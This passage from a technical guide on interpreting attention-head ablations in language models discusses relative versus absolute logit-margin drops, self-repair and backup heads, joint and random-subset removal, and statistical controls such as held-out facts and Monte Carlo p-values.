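| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

In question 1, the gap is only 0.12, so a modest change becomes 215%. Question 2 is more misleading because the ratio looks like more than full recovery, even though the subset scored worse than the intact model did on either version. That low score makes the numerator negative, and the denominator is also negative because the intact model did better on the corrupted question than on the original.

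Wu and Barez propose a score that stays between 0 and 1:

1 − min(|intact − subset| / |intact − corrupted|, 1)

The bounded score works well for testing whether a subset reproduces the model's behaviour, since overshooting and undershooting are both failures there. It works less well for localisation. If we applied the formula to single heads, with R as the deviation, a head whose removal lowers the margin by 40% and one whose removal raises it by 40% would both score 0.6. Wu and Barez also give questions 1 and 3 the same score, 0.00, although the subset overshoots the intact model in question 1 and falls short of it in question 3. A head study should keep the sign of the change and exclude facts with small or negative margins.

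*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find such subsets, has a separate score for each aim. One score increases with the ratio, and the other measures how far the ratio is from 1.

The heads' relative drops needn't add up to 100%. MLP layers also contribute to the margin, opposing heads have negative drops, and later layers can react differently when several heads are missing. For example, if ablating either of two heads on its own makes recall fail, each has a relative drop of 100%.

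### Large drops that leave the answer unchanged

Ablating a head can cause a large drop in the margin without changing any answers. If D(clean) falls from 6.0 to 3.0, "Paris" still scores well above "Rome". On a fact where the margin is only 0.3, a drop of 0.4 changes the answer. The size of the drop measures how much the head contributes, but whether the answer changes also depends on the margin before ablation.

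Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, measured both effects in models trained on medical questions. They edited neurons in the MLP layers, not attention heads. For each neuron, they replaced the sizes of its output weights with their average and kept the signs, which keeps the neuron but removes its precise weighting. Their score, written D(clean) here, is the logit difference between the right option and the strongest wrong one on a single prompt. In AlphaMed-7B, editing the top-ranked neuron lowered this difference by 0.595 on questions the model had answered correctly, but raised the model's accuracy over all the questions by 0.33 percentage points.

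The rival is the wrong option with the highest logit in the unedited model, and it stays fixed after the edit. This makes the two logit differences comparable, but the drop can understate the damage. Suppose the logits are 10 for "Paris", 8 for "Rome" and 7 for "Lyon", and removing a head changes them to 9, 8 and 8.5. The difference between "Paris" and "Rome" falls from 2 to 1, but the lead of "Paris" over its strongest rival, now "Lyon", falls from 2 to 0.5. If "Lyon" had risen to 9.5, the model would have given the wrong answer while D(clean) was still positive. Counting how often the top answer changes would detect this case.

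### A change in the scale of all the logits

Removing a head can shrink all the logits by a common factor. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If the head's output was cancelling part of that vector, removing the head makes the vector larger, so the division shrinks the rest of the vector more.

Suppose that ablating a head shrinks every logit by 20%. In the worked example, D(clean) falls from 4.0 to 3.2 and D(corrupted) rises from −3.0 to −2.4. The margin falls from 7.0 to 5.6, so the absolute drop is 1.4 and the relative drop is 20%. For another fact with a margin of 2.0, the absolute drop is only 0.4, but the relative drop is still 20%. The model becomes less confident, but the order of the answers stays the same on every prompt, so the 20% drop does not show that the head stores a fifth of every fact.

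A nearly identical relative drop on all facts is therefore a reason to suspect that the ablation has shrunk the logits in general. Researchers can check whether the logit differences between tokens unrelated to the facts, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", have shrunk by the same percentage. They can also rescale the ablated model's logits to have the same standard deviation over the vocabulary as the intact model's, then recompute the drop, which would return to zero in this example. Rescaling can overcorrect if the head contributed much of the spread in the logits, so it makes sense to report the drop with and without it.

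Removing the head in the first table shrinks D(clean) by 35% and D(corrupted) by 20%, so it does more than scale both margins by the same factor. A common 20% reduction could explain the whole drop on the corrupted prompt and 0.8 of the 1.4 drop on the clean prompt, which leaves 0.6 unexplained.

### Comparing facts and models

A head adds to the logit difference and, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, can't easily multiply it by 1.5. The absolute drop is therefore the more natural measure of what a head does. The relative drop also depends on the rest of the model. If a head adds 2 logits to the margin for each of two facts, and other components add 2 for one fact and 14 for the other, the head's relative drops are 50% and 12.5%. Comparing the absolute drops shows whether the head contributes equally to both facts, while the relative drops indicate how much recall of each fact depends on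 the head.

Averages in logits can still hide large differences between relations. For the expert that Lu and colleagues restored in Qwen3, the increase was 1.387 for prompts about where a person worked (only five prompts) and 0.018 for prompts about genre (only seven). The average also depends on which cases are included. It is 0.463 over all 128 test cases, including 26 where the effect was exactly zero, and 0.513 over the 116 cases where the expert was active on the clean prompt.

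Comparisons between models are harder because models differ in how far apart their logits typically are. Shreyas and colleagues handle this by dividing the drop by each model's average D(clean). They edited the 32 top-ranked neurons together in six medical models:

| Model | Drop in logits | Share of average D(clean) | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed-8B | 3.20 | 11.6% | 8.7 |
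| AlphaMed-7B | 2.70 | 12.8% | 8.0 |
| MedGemma | 1.69 | 9.2% | 5.7 |
| BioMed-L3 | 1.36 | 11.3% | 7.0 |
| Meditron | 0.64 | 13.1% | 6.7 |
| AFM-OpenMed | 0.53 | 9.9% | 6.0 |

The largest drop in logits is six times the smallest, but as a share of D(clean) the drops all lie between 9% and 13%. The losses of accuracy are also fairly similar. Meditron has the second-smallest drop in logits but the largest relative drop. The average D(clean), calculated from these figures, ranges from about 5 logits in Meditron to about 28 in AlphaMed-8B. The relative drop is more informative for comparing these models.

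Here, as with facts, a ratio of averages has the advantage that no single prompt can bring the denominator to zero. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses such a ratio for a different comparison between models. It divides the average gain from an intervention by the average gain from a reference patch, which restores the last token's vector after every remaining layer. The ratio can exceed 1 because the reference patch's gain isn't an upper limit.

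Dividing by the average logit difference doesn't make two models fully comparable. A larger denominator may mean that a model uses a wider range of logits, or that it is better at telling the right answer from the rival. A 5% drop from a single head is also more striking in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, than in GPT-2 small, which has 144. In every model, however, a drop of 1 in D(clean) divides the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by about 2.7. Comparisons between models should therefore include the drops in both logits and percentages.

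### The relative drop and the recovered fraction

Patching studies often report a percentage that looks like R and has the same denominator. They run the corrupted prompt, restore the head's output from the clean prompt, and compute:

recovered fraction = [D(corrupted, with the head restored) − D(corrupted)] / M

Nguyen and colleagues call this sufficiency and rank heads by its average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best single head for choosing a logical rule recovered more than 30% of the gap. They also insert a head's corrupted output into the clean run and compute what they call necessity:

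necessity = [D_h(clean) − D(corrupted)] / M

A lower necessity value means that the head is more necessary, which is easy to misread. Subtracting the value from 1 gives [D(clean) − D_h(clean)] / M, the clean-side drop as a share of the margin. Counterfactual ablation leaves the corrupted run unchanged, so 1 − necessity equals R for this type of ablation.

We can compare the scores on the head from the first table. Suppose that no other component reacts to the changes, so that every effect simply adds up. The difference between the head's contributions on the two prompts is then 2.0, whatever constant replacement the study used:

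| Score | Intervention | Change in logits | Share of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop | Remove the head in both runs | 1.4 + 0.6 | 29% |
| 1 − necessity | Put its corrupted output into the clean run | 2.0 | 29% |
| Recovered fraction | Put its clean output into the corrupted run | 2.0 | 29% |
| Recovery in Zheng and Shi | Remove it in the corrupted run only | 0.6 | 9% |

The relative drop and the recovered fraction agree here only because the heads' effects add up. If two heads produce the margin only when both are active, each has an R of 100%, but restoring one alone recovers nothing. If either head is enough to produce the full margin, each has an R of 0%, but restoring one alone recovers all of it. So restoring a head with an R of 30% may not recover 30% of the margin, and a large gap between the two figures is evidence that the head's effect depends on other components.

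### Reading a table of heads

The following results are invented. The intact model has D(clean) = 5.0 and D(corrupted) = −3.0, so M is 8.0. The study replaced each head's output with the same constant in both runs.

| Head | D_h(clean) | D_h(corrupted) | M_h | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | −1.5 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.0 | −3.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 36% |
| 3 | 3.5 | −2.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30% |
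| 4 | 2.2 | −5.5 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 5 | 5.9 | −3.7 | 9.6 | −1.6 | −20% |
| 6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 8.7 | 109% |

Removing head 1 weakens the right answer on both prompts, by 1.8 logits for the Eiffel Tower and 1.5 for the Colosseum. We would expect this from a head that conveys the location of landmarks in general.

Replacing head 2's output with a constant lowers the logit difference by 3.0 on the clean prompt but has little effect on the corrupted one. The head may convey something about the Eiffel Tower but not about the Colosseum. The constant could also happen to resemble the head's output on the Colosseum prompt, in which case the replacement would change little there. Trying another replacement would help distinguish these explanations.

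Ablating head 3 reduces both logit differences by exactly 30%. This suggests that the ablation changed the scale of all the logits, so the next step is to look at the logits of unrelated tokens.

Head 4 pushes the output strongly towards "Paris" on both prompts and contributes almost nothing to distinguishing the landmarks. If we measured only the clean prompt, its drop of 2.8 would make it look more important than head 1.

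Ablating head 5 makes the model favour the correct city for each prompt more strongly, so the head normally weakens that preference.

Removing head 6 eliminates the margin and slightly reverses it. The head may be essential for recall, or removing it may have damaged the model more generally. The separate logits of the two answers would help show which.

A report on an experiment like this should give readers enough information to recalculate the scores:

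- D(clean) and D(corrupted), averaged over the facts, with and without each head
- the rival answer, and whether it stays fixed after the removal
- the replacement, and the runs in which the researchers inserted it
- the absolute drop in logits, with its clean and corrupted sides
- the formula for any percentage, including whether it pools the facts or averages their ratios
- the minimum margin, and how many facts it excluded
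- the spread of the drops across facts and relations, with confidence intervals
- how often the top answer changed
- for comparisons between models, each model's average margin and number of heads

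## Backup heads, opposing heads and joint removal

A head can contribute a lot to the margin even if removing it causes only a small drop. Without the head, later layers receive a different input and may add more to "Paris", which hides part of the loss. A large drop can also exaggerate the head's own contribution, because later heads may fail without its output.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

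Let o be the head's output at the last position, after the output projection, and õ its replacement. Let u be the direction in the residual stream that raises "Paris" relative to "Rome", and σ the divisor in the final normalisation. Then, on the clean prompt:

direct effect = u·(o − õ) / σ

total effect = D(clean) − D_h(clean)

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

To measure a head's direct effect, we remove the head while holding every other component, and σ, at its value in the intact run. To measure its total effect, we let them all change. For example, a head might contribute 2.0 logits directly, while removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. Self-repair is then 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If removing the head lowers the difference by 3.0 instead, self-repair is −1.0, meaning that later components contributed less to the logit difference without the head. To get the same quantities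 for the margin, we subtract their values on the corrupted prompt from those on the clean one.

This definition comes from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), which applies it to the logit of the correct next token instead of a difference between two answers.

### Backup heads in the task with John and Mary

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the best-known example in 2022, in GPT-2 small. Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output, but the model still favoured "Mary" after the researchers removed all three. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, contributed more than before.

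Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backup heads made up for part of the loss, they removed the name movers again and held the backup heads' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference was 0.57 lower than when those outputs could change.

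The backup heads account for only part of the self-repair in this task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the right name's logit but lower it less when the name movers are removed.

Which heads count as backups also depends on the test. Kevin Wang and colleagues thought that four of the eight behaved much like name movers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with those from a prompt with unrelated names, and found that three of these four had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 2 of layer 10 behaved more like a backup, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were missing. Wang and colleagues had used average outputs as replacements and selected the backups by their direct effects.

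### Self-repair on factual prompts

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in factual recall, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. The CounterFact prompts are probably the same ones that Saynova and colleagues later checked for shortcuts, so the model could have guessed some of the answers.

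For most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. If later layers only built on what the layer wrote, its total effect should be at least as large. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that contributed 2 logits directly would then lower the answer's logit by only 0.6.

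The self-repair had two sources. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP layers also tended to lower the top answer's logit, and lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all the self-repair came from these MLP layers.

Kevin Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The 70% figure applies to whole layers, and a single head may behave differently.

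Rushing and Nanda removed single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that directly supported the correct token raised that token's logit. Researchers therefore can't correct a drop for self-repair by multiplying it by a standard factor.

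### The share due to the final normalisation

Self-repair can occur even when no later head or MLP layer reacts. If removing a head makes the final vector shorter, the final normalisation scales up everything that remains. With S and S′ as the divisors before and after the removal, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·(original logit) − (S/S′)·(direct effect)

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 direct effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where its direct effect was largest, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

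Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the value on each token to between 0% and 100%. They treat this as a rough indication. (Their discussion also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

The percentage should be smaller for a typical logit difference. Rescaling by 1.02 adds 0.20 to a logit of 10 but only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4. Normalisation also does not explain the backup name movers, which kept about 80% of the growth in their effects when Gong and colleagues held all the normalisation divisors at their intact values.

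### Backups or standing opposition?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair comes from fixed connections already active in the intact model, not from a reaction to damage. A later component may always subtract in proportion to what an earlier one writes, so it subtracts less when the earlier output is missing.

They tested this on statements of fact that four models had to judge true or false. In each model, they identified one or two MLP neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the true-or-false signal in these neurons from its full value (a dose of 1) through none (0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. A straight line described most of the responses:

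contribution = constant + γ·dose

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component supported the right verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the contributions at ½ and −½, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual and that later components don't switch on at some threshold. It doesn't show that all of them oppose the right answer in the intact model. A backup that contributes 0 at full signal and 2 when there is none can also follow a straight line with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, but the difference matters for interpreting a drop. In this invented example, an early head contributes 3 logits directly, and a later component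 either opposes it or backs it up:

| | Later component opposes | Later component is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Its contribution in the intact model | −2 | 0 |
| Its contribution without the early head | 0 | 2 |
| Drop from removing the early head | 1 | 1 |
| Drop from removing the later component | −2 | 0 |
| Drop from removing both | 1 | 3 |

Removing the early head lowers the score by 1 in both cases. If the later component opposes the early head, this drop correctly measures the early head's net contribution after the later component subtracts its usual share, and the direct effect of 3 overstates it. If the later component is a backup, the early head supplies all 3 logits in the intact model, so the drop of 1 understates its contribution. Researchers can distinguish the two cases from the later component's contribution in the intact run.

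Opposition is common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer's output tends to cancel part of the previous layer's in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

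Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because the interventions differ. Swapping one neuron's value for its value on a matched statement need not shorten the final vector, whereas replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text often does. In the true-or-false experiments, the later components all had weights linked to words for truth or falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small, where the responses of seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed straight lines, all with negative slopes. Neither task asks the model to complete a fact, so we don't yet know how much self-repair on a prompt like "The Eiffel Tower is in" comes from standing opposition.

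### Heads that lower the right answer's score

Some heads directly oppose the answer the model is about to give. In the task with John and Mary, the two harmful heads, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, perform *copy suppression*. If earlier layers predict a word that appears in the prompt, these heads attend to that word and lower its logit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of these heads raised the logit difference by 1.25 and 0.83 respectively.

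An opposing head has a negative drop in a table of margins. Suppose it lowers "Paris" by 0.8 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and "Rome" by 0.8 on the Colosseum prompt. Removing it raises D(clean) by 0.8 and lowers D(corrupted) by 0.8, so the margin grows by 1.6.

This doesn't mean that the model would be better without the head. Researchers usually keep only facts that the model gets right, so a head that lowers the score of whatever the model currently predicts will always seem to oppose the right answer. On the discarded facts, which the model gets wrong, the same head may lower the score of a wrong answer.

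The size and even the sign of such a head's effect depend on other heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed the name movers, the layer-10 head switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it by 0.27. It had much less to suppress because the heads that promote "Mary" were gone.

Copy suppression in this strict form should matter less for factual recall, where the answer isn't in the prompt. The opposition that McGrath and colleagues found on factual prompts came mainly from late MLP layers. A sweep over attention heads wouldn't ablate these layers themselves, but they would still shrink the drops from ablating the heads they oppose.

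### Redundant heads and dependent heads

Two heads may be redundant, so that either is enough (an OR case), or dependent, so that the model needs both (an AND case). Suppose that the intact margin is 6 and that two heads together account for 4 of it:

| Relationship | Remove head 1 | Remove head 2 | Sum of the two drops | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
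| Both are needed (AND) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Contributions add up | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The joint drop is the same in all three cases, but the single drops of the dependent heads sum to more than the intact margin. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops. It is 3.8 for the redundant heads, −4.0 for the dependent heads and 0 when the contributions are additive.

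A head can rank high when its clean output is restored in a corrupted run but lower when it is spoiled in a clean run, or the reverse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring the top-ranked name mover raised the logit difference by 2.58, while spoiling it lowered the difference by only 0.29 and ranked it 12th. Heads that detect the repeated name "John" had almost no effect when restored alone, because the corrupted prompt contained no repeated name, but all ranked among the top 26 when spoiled.

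Vaidyanathan and colleagues also paired the heads that detect or pass on information about the repeated name with the heads that use that information to steer the name movers away from "John". As expected for dependent heads, the interaction was negative in all 36 pairs, meaning that removing one head reduced the other's effect, by up to 0.5 logits.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections between components in the same task by whether restoring or spoiling reveals them. It labels a connection AND if only spoiling reveals it, OR if only restoring does, and additive if both do. Removing one OR connection changed the output very little, but this partly follows from how OR connections were selected. A more informative result is that OR connections into the same component nearly always came from heads with the same function,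 while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. Additive connections contributed the most to the output, which is some support for studies that remove one head at a time.

Applying this test to a list of heads requires only a restoring sweep in addition to the ablation sweep. The labels depend on the cut-offs. If the spoiling sweep keeps many more connections than the restoring sweep, some additive connections will be mislabelled as AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the same number of connections from each sweep.

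### Measuring only the direct path

Leaving later components out of the measurement avoids self-repair with the least compute. One ordinary run is enough to calculate every head's direct contribution at the last position, since each head's output only has to be multiplied by u. Subtracting a particular replacement's contribution from the head's own gives the direct effect of that replacement.

The direct effect excludes everything a head does through later layers. A head that gathers information at "Tower" has a direct effect of zero, because its output reaches the last position only through later attention heads. A head whose output a later MLP layer turns into "Paris" also has a direct effect of zero. The direct effect also leaves out any standing opposition from other heads, so it can be much larger than the head's net contribution.

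Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching as a compromise. It passes the changed output along chosen routes and holds the other routes at their intact values. For example, researchers might let a head influence the MLP layers but not later heads. They need to choose the routes in advance, and the frozen components receive inputs that no longer match their outputs.

For most studies, comparing each head's direct and total effects is enough. A head with a large direct effect but a small drop in answer margin is a good candidate for joint removal with later components.

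### Removing heads in groups

Joint removal can reveal redundancy, but the number of possible groups of heads grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Researchers need a way to choose which groups to test.

Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads that researchers already consider important. They measure the effect of removing each other head twice, first with this set intact and then with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 runs over the prompts, about twice as many as an ordinary sweep.

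In Gong and colleagues' ranking, which relied on removing three heads, a randomly chosen backup head placed above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best score based only on the intact model, the figure was 67%. It was about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads. But backups are rare, and the ranking's average precision was only 0.56, so the top places still included a fair number of other heads.

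Factual recall studies can use a version that takes even less compute, because both answers are known. Researchers run the prompts with and without the important heads and compare each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. This method reached 97% on the same test, but the test favours it because the original researchers had identified the backup heads in much the same way.

Both versions need a good starting set. If neither of two redundant heads shows a drop, the set will include neither. Results from the name-moving task may not carry over to other mechanisms. Across 12 further tests, Gong and colleagues' score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of self-repair they measured directly. None of these tests involved factual recall.

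A model's weights can suggest which heads to remove together, without a prior sweep. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated how closely the directions each component writes to match those that later components read from. This took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small. One group contained all five heads that copy repeated sequences and two of the three name movers. Removing it reduced the model's ability to copy from the prompt by 94.7%. The map shows which heads could communicate but not whether they do on a given fact, so each group still needs an ablation test.

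### Cumulative removal

A cumulative curve shows the margin as researchers remove more heads, usually starting with the one that had the largest single drop. Suppose the margin is 6, head A contributes 2, and B and C are the redundant pair from the table. The margin falls from 6 to 4 without A, to 3.9 without A and B, and to 0 without all three. Removing C before B would have put the same final drop at B, so the drop doesn't show that C is crucial.

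Ranking the heads again after each removal helps, because C's drop rises from 0.1 to 3.9 once B is gone. Choosing five heads out of 144 this way takes about 720 evaluations instead of 144. The method still reveals C's effect only if B is removed first, and B looks unimportant.

The cumulative curve can also turn upwards as more heads are removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified for the name task, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they removed all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads supported the right name while the 26 were present, but favoured the wrong one once those were removed. A cumulative curve should therefore include random removal orders for comparison, and its lowest point doesn't mark the full set of heads involved.

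### Random subsets

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, never test heads individually. They remove many random subsets, record the model's accuracy each time, and fit a linear model:

score = baseline + Σⱼ xⱼ·sⱼ + error

Here sⱼ is 1 if head j is removed and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is its estimated effect. The fit penalises non-zero effects, so it favours explanations with few heads. If only a few heads matter, the method needs up to 50 times fewer evaluations than a greedy search that re-ranks the heads after every removal. Zeroing as few as five of the heads the method found lowered performance on the target task by up to 60%. The tasks included mathematics and programming but not factual recall.

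The linear model treats interactions between heads as error, yet random subsets can still reveal redundant heads, because they sometimes remove both. Applied to the earlier table of paired heads, with no penalty, the method would estimate the following drop for each head:

| Relationship | Each head missing in 10% of runs | Each head missing in 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
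| Both are needed (AND) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Contributions add up | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the random subsets are small, the estimates are close to the drops from removing each head alone and have the same bias. When half of the heads are removed, each head gets an equal share of the joint drop, but the three relationships can no longer be told apart. A model without half of its heads may also fail at everything, leaving no useful score to fit. Random subsets are therefore best for shortlisting heads. Researchers can then remove the shortlisted heads singly and in pairs to find out how they depend on each other.

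## Controls and statistics for a claimed head

A sweep over attention heads always produces a ranking, even if no head matters much for the facts being tested. Suppose that removing any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has no average effect on the margin across all possible facts, but raises or lowers it on individual facts. If each head's average drop, measured on a limited sample of facts, has a standard error of 0.1 logits, and these errors are independent, the largest drop will be about 0.26 logits by chance. Under the same assumptions, the largest drop among Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads will be about 0.32 logits.

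A head can also reach the top of the ranking because removing it harms the model on any text, or because of how it was selected. If researchers choose heads that add directly to the logit of "Paris", removing them will tend to lower that logit whether or not the heads contribute to recall. Researchers therefore need to test the selected heads on new facts and other tasks, and compare them with other heads.

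### Separate facts for choosing and testing heads

The simplest protection against heads that show large drops by chance is to split the facts into discovery and held-out sets before the sweep. Researchers choose heads using the discovery set, then measure those heads' drops again on the held-out set. In the example above, the top head's expected drop on held-out facts is zero.

Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* follows this design, using GPT-2 small and a copying task. The model reads four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang generated 200 of these prompts, using half to choose heads and the other half to test them. The control task was a set of 200 addition problems.

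Accuracy was too close to its limits on both tasks (99.5% on copying and 0.0% on arithmetic), so Huang scored the log-probability of the right answer.

Splitting the prompts doesn't protect against a misplaced hook, because a wrong edit can have the same effect on new prompts as on old ones. Drops measured with the faulty hook, which was placed after the output projection, had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct drops.

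With the correct hook, the top five heads were three in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. On the held-out prompts, removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

Head rankings will probably be less stable on factual prompts than on Huang's prompts, which are random words in one fixed pattern. Facts belong to different relations, which may use different heads. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that the most important heads for recalling a book's language differ from those for classifying an animal. A random split puts both relations in both halves, so it tests only whether the ranking holds for more facts of the same kinds. A claim about factual recall in general also needs a test on held-out relations.

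The split should also keep all prompts about one subject together, because two prompts about the Eiffel Tower aren't independent evidence. In their study of facts that change over time, Niwa and colleagues kept each combination of subject and relation on one side of the split, and used five such splits.

If researchers choose heads in several steps, they need new prompts for the final test. In *ObserverBench* (2026), the researchers ranked 784 heads by their attention, ablated only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts, and kept eight. They then tested these eight on 256 further prompts.

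### Random heads and the Monte Carlo p-value

A drop that recurs on held-out facts may still be unremarkable if ablating other heads lowers the margin as much. Huang ablated 1,000 random sets of five heads, drawn from the model's 144. The average drop was 0.029, and 90% of the drops were between −0.033 and 0.113. No random set matched the 0.412 drop from ablating the claimed heads.

A Monte Carlo p-value measures how unusual the selected heads are among random ones. If k of B random sets have an effect at least as large as the selected set's, then

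p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both k and B counts the selected set as one of the draws. This keeps the p-value above zero, because no finite number of draws could justify a value of zero. In Huang's study, k was 0 and B was 1,000, so p was 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

The number of draws limits how small the p-value can be. The limit matters more in a study that tests several sets of heads, since one of them may look unusual by chance. The Holm correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest of 12 p-values by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on:

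| Random sets | Smallest possible p | Smallest possible p after correcting for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in a vision-language model. When they stopped the heads from attending to the image, two of the sets caused damage 17 to 19 standard deviations above the mean of 250 random sets. The corrected p-value was 0.048, the smallest corrected value that 250 draws allow. A p-value near this limit is a poor measure of the size of the effect, so a report should also give the effect and the spread of the random sets.

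A single random set of heads is a poor comparison because scores vary widely between random sets. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set from Pythia 1B raised the score from a baseline of 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more random sets averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, all below the first. Kadir and Sonntag forced heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the answer followed. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets was unusual compared with them. A study with only one random set could have found that its heads were much better or much worse than random, depending on the draw.

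In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) average the results of removing five random sets of heads at each set size. This average is a steadier baseline than a single set, but a comparison with only five sets can't give a p-value below about 0.17. They rely instead on a regression that combines the results for many set sizes.

Huang's 1,000 random sets required no extra model runs, because the drops from removing each head alone had already been measured and only needed averaging. Averaging doesn't work if researchers remove the selected heads together, since one head can compensate for the loss of another. Each random set then needs its own joint removal. For 1,000 sets and 200 facts, with a clean and a corrupted prompt for each fact, that is 400,000 prompt runs.

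### Heads from the same layers

Random heads are too easy a comparison if the selected heads lie in layers where removing almost any head is harmful. Layer-matched controls take the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. Huang's layer-matched sets had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, and excluded the five selected heads. The average drop for these sets was 0.051, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.412 for the selected heads. Again, none of the 1,000 draws reached the selected heads' drop.

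This control is weaker for a single head because GPT-2 small has only 11 other heads in the same layer. The p-value can't be lower than 1/12, or about 0.083, however many random draws researchers make. Huang's five heads have 10,164 possible layer-matched sets, which allows a much lower p-value.

A large drop can be much less remarkable when compared with the drops from other heads in the same layer. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) describes a head in Gemma 4 31B whose removal lowered performance on the study's task by 53.3 points. The average drop for heads in that layer was 25.9 points, and three other heads produced larger drops than this one, so its p-value was 4/32, or 0.125. The head was among the more important ones in its layer, but the data did not justify singling it out.

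### Heads with equally large contributions

Heads also differ in how much they add to the residual stream. Removing a head with a large output changes the input of later layers more, so it may do more damage regardless of what the output contains. *ObserverBench* matches each control head to the selected head by layer, shared keys and values, and approximate output size. It doesn't match them by ablation drop, which would have removed the difference being measured. Niwa and colleagues used a similar control.

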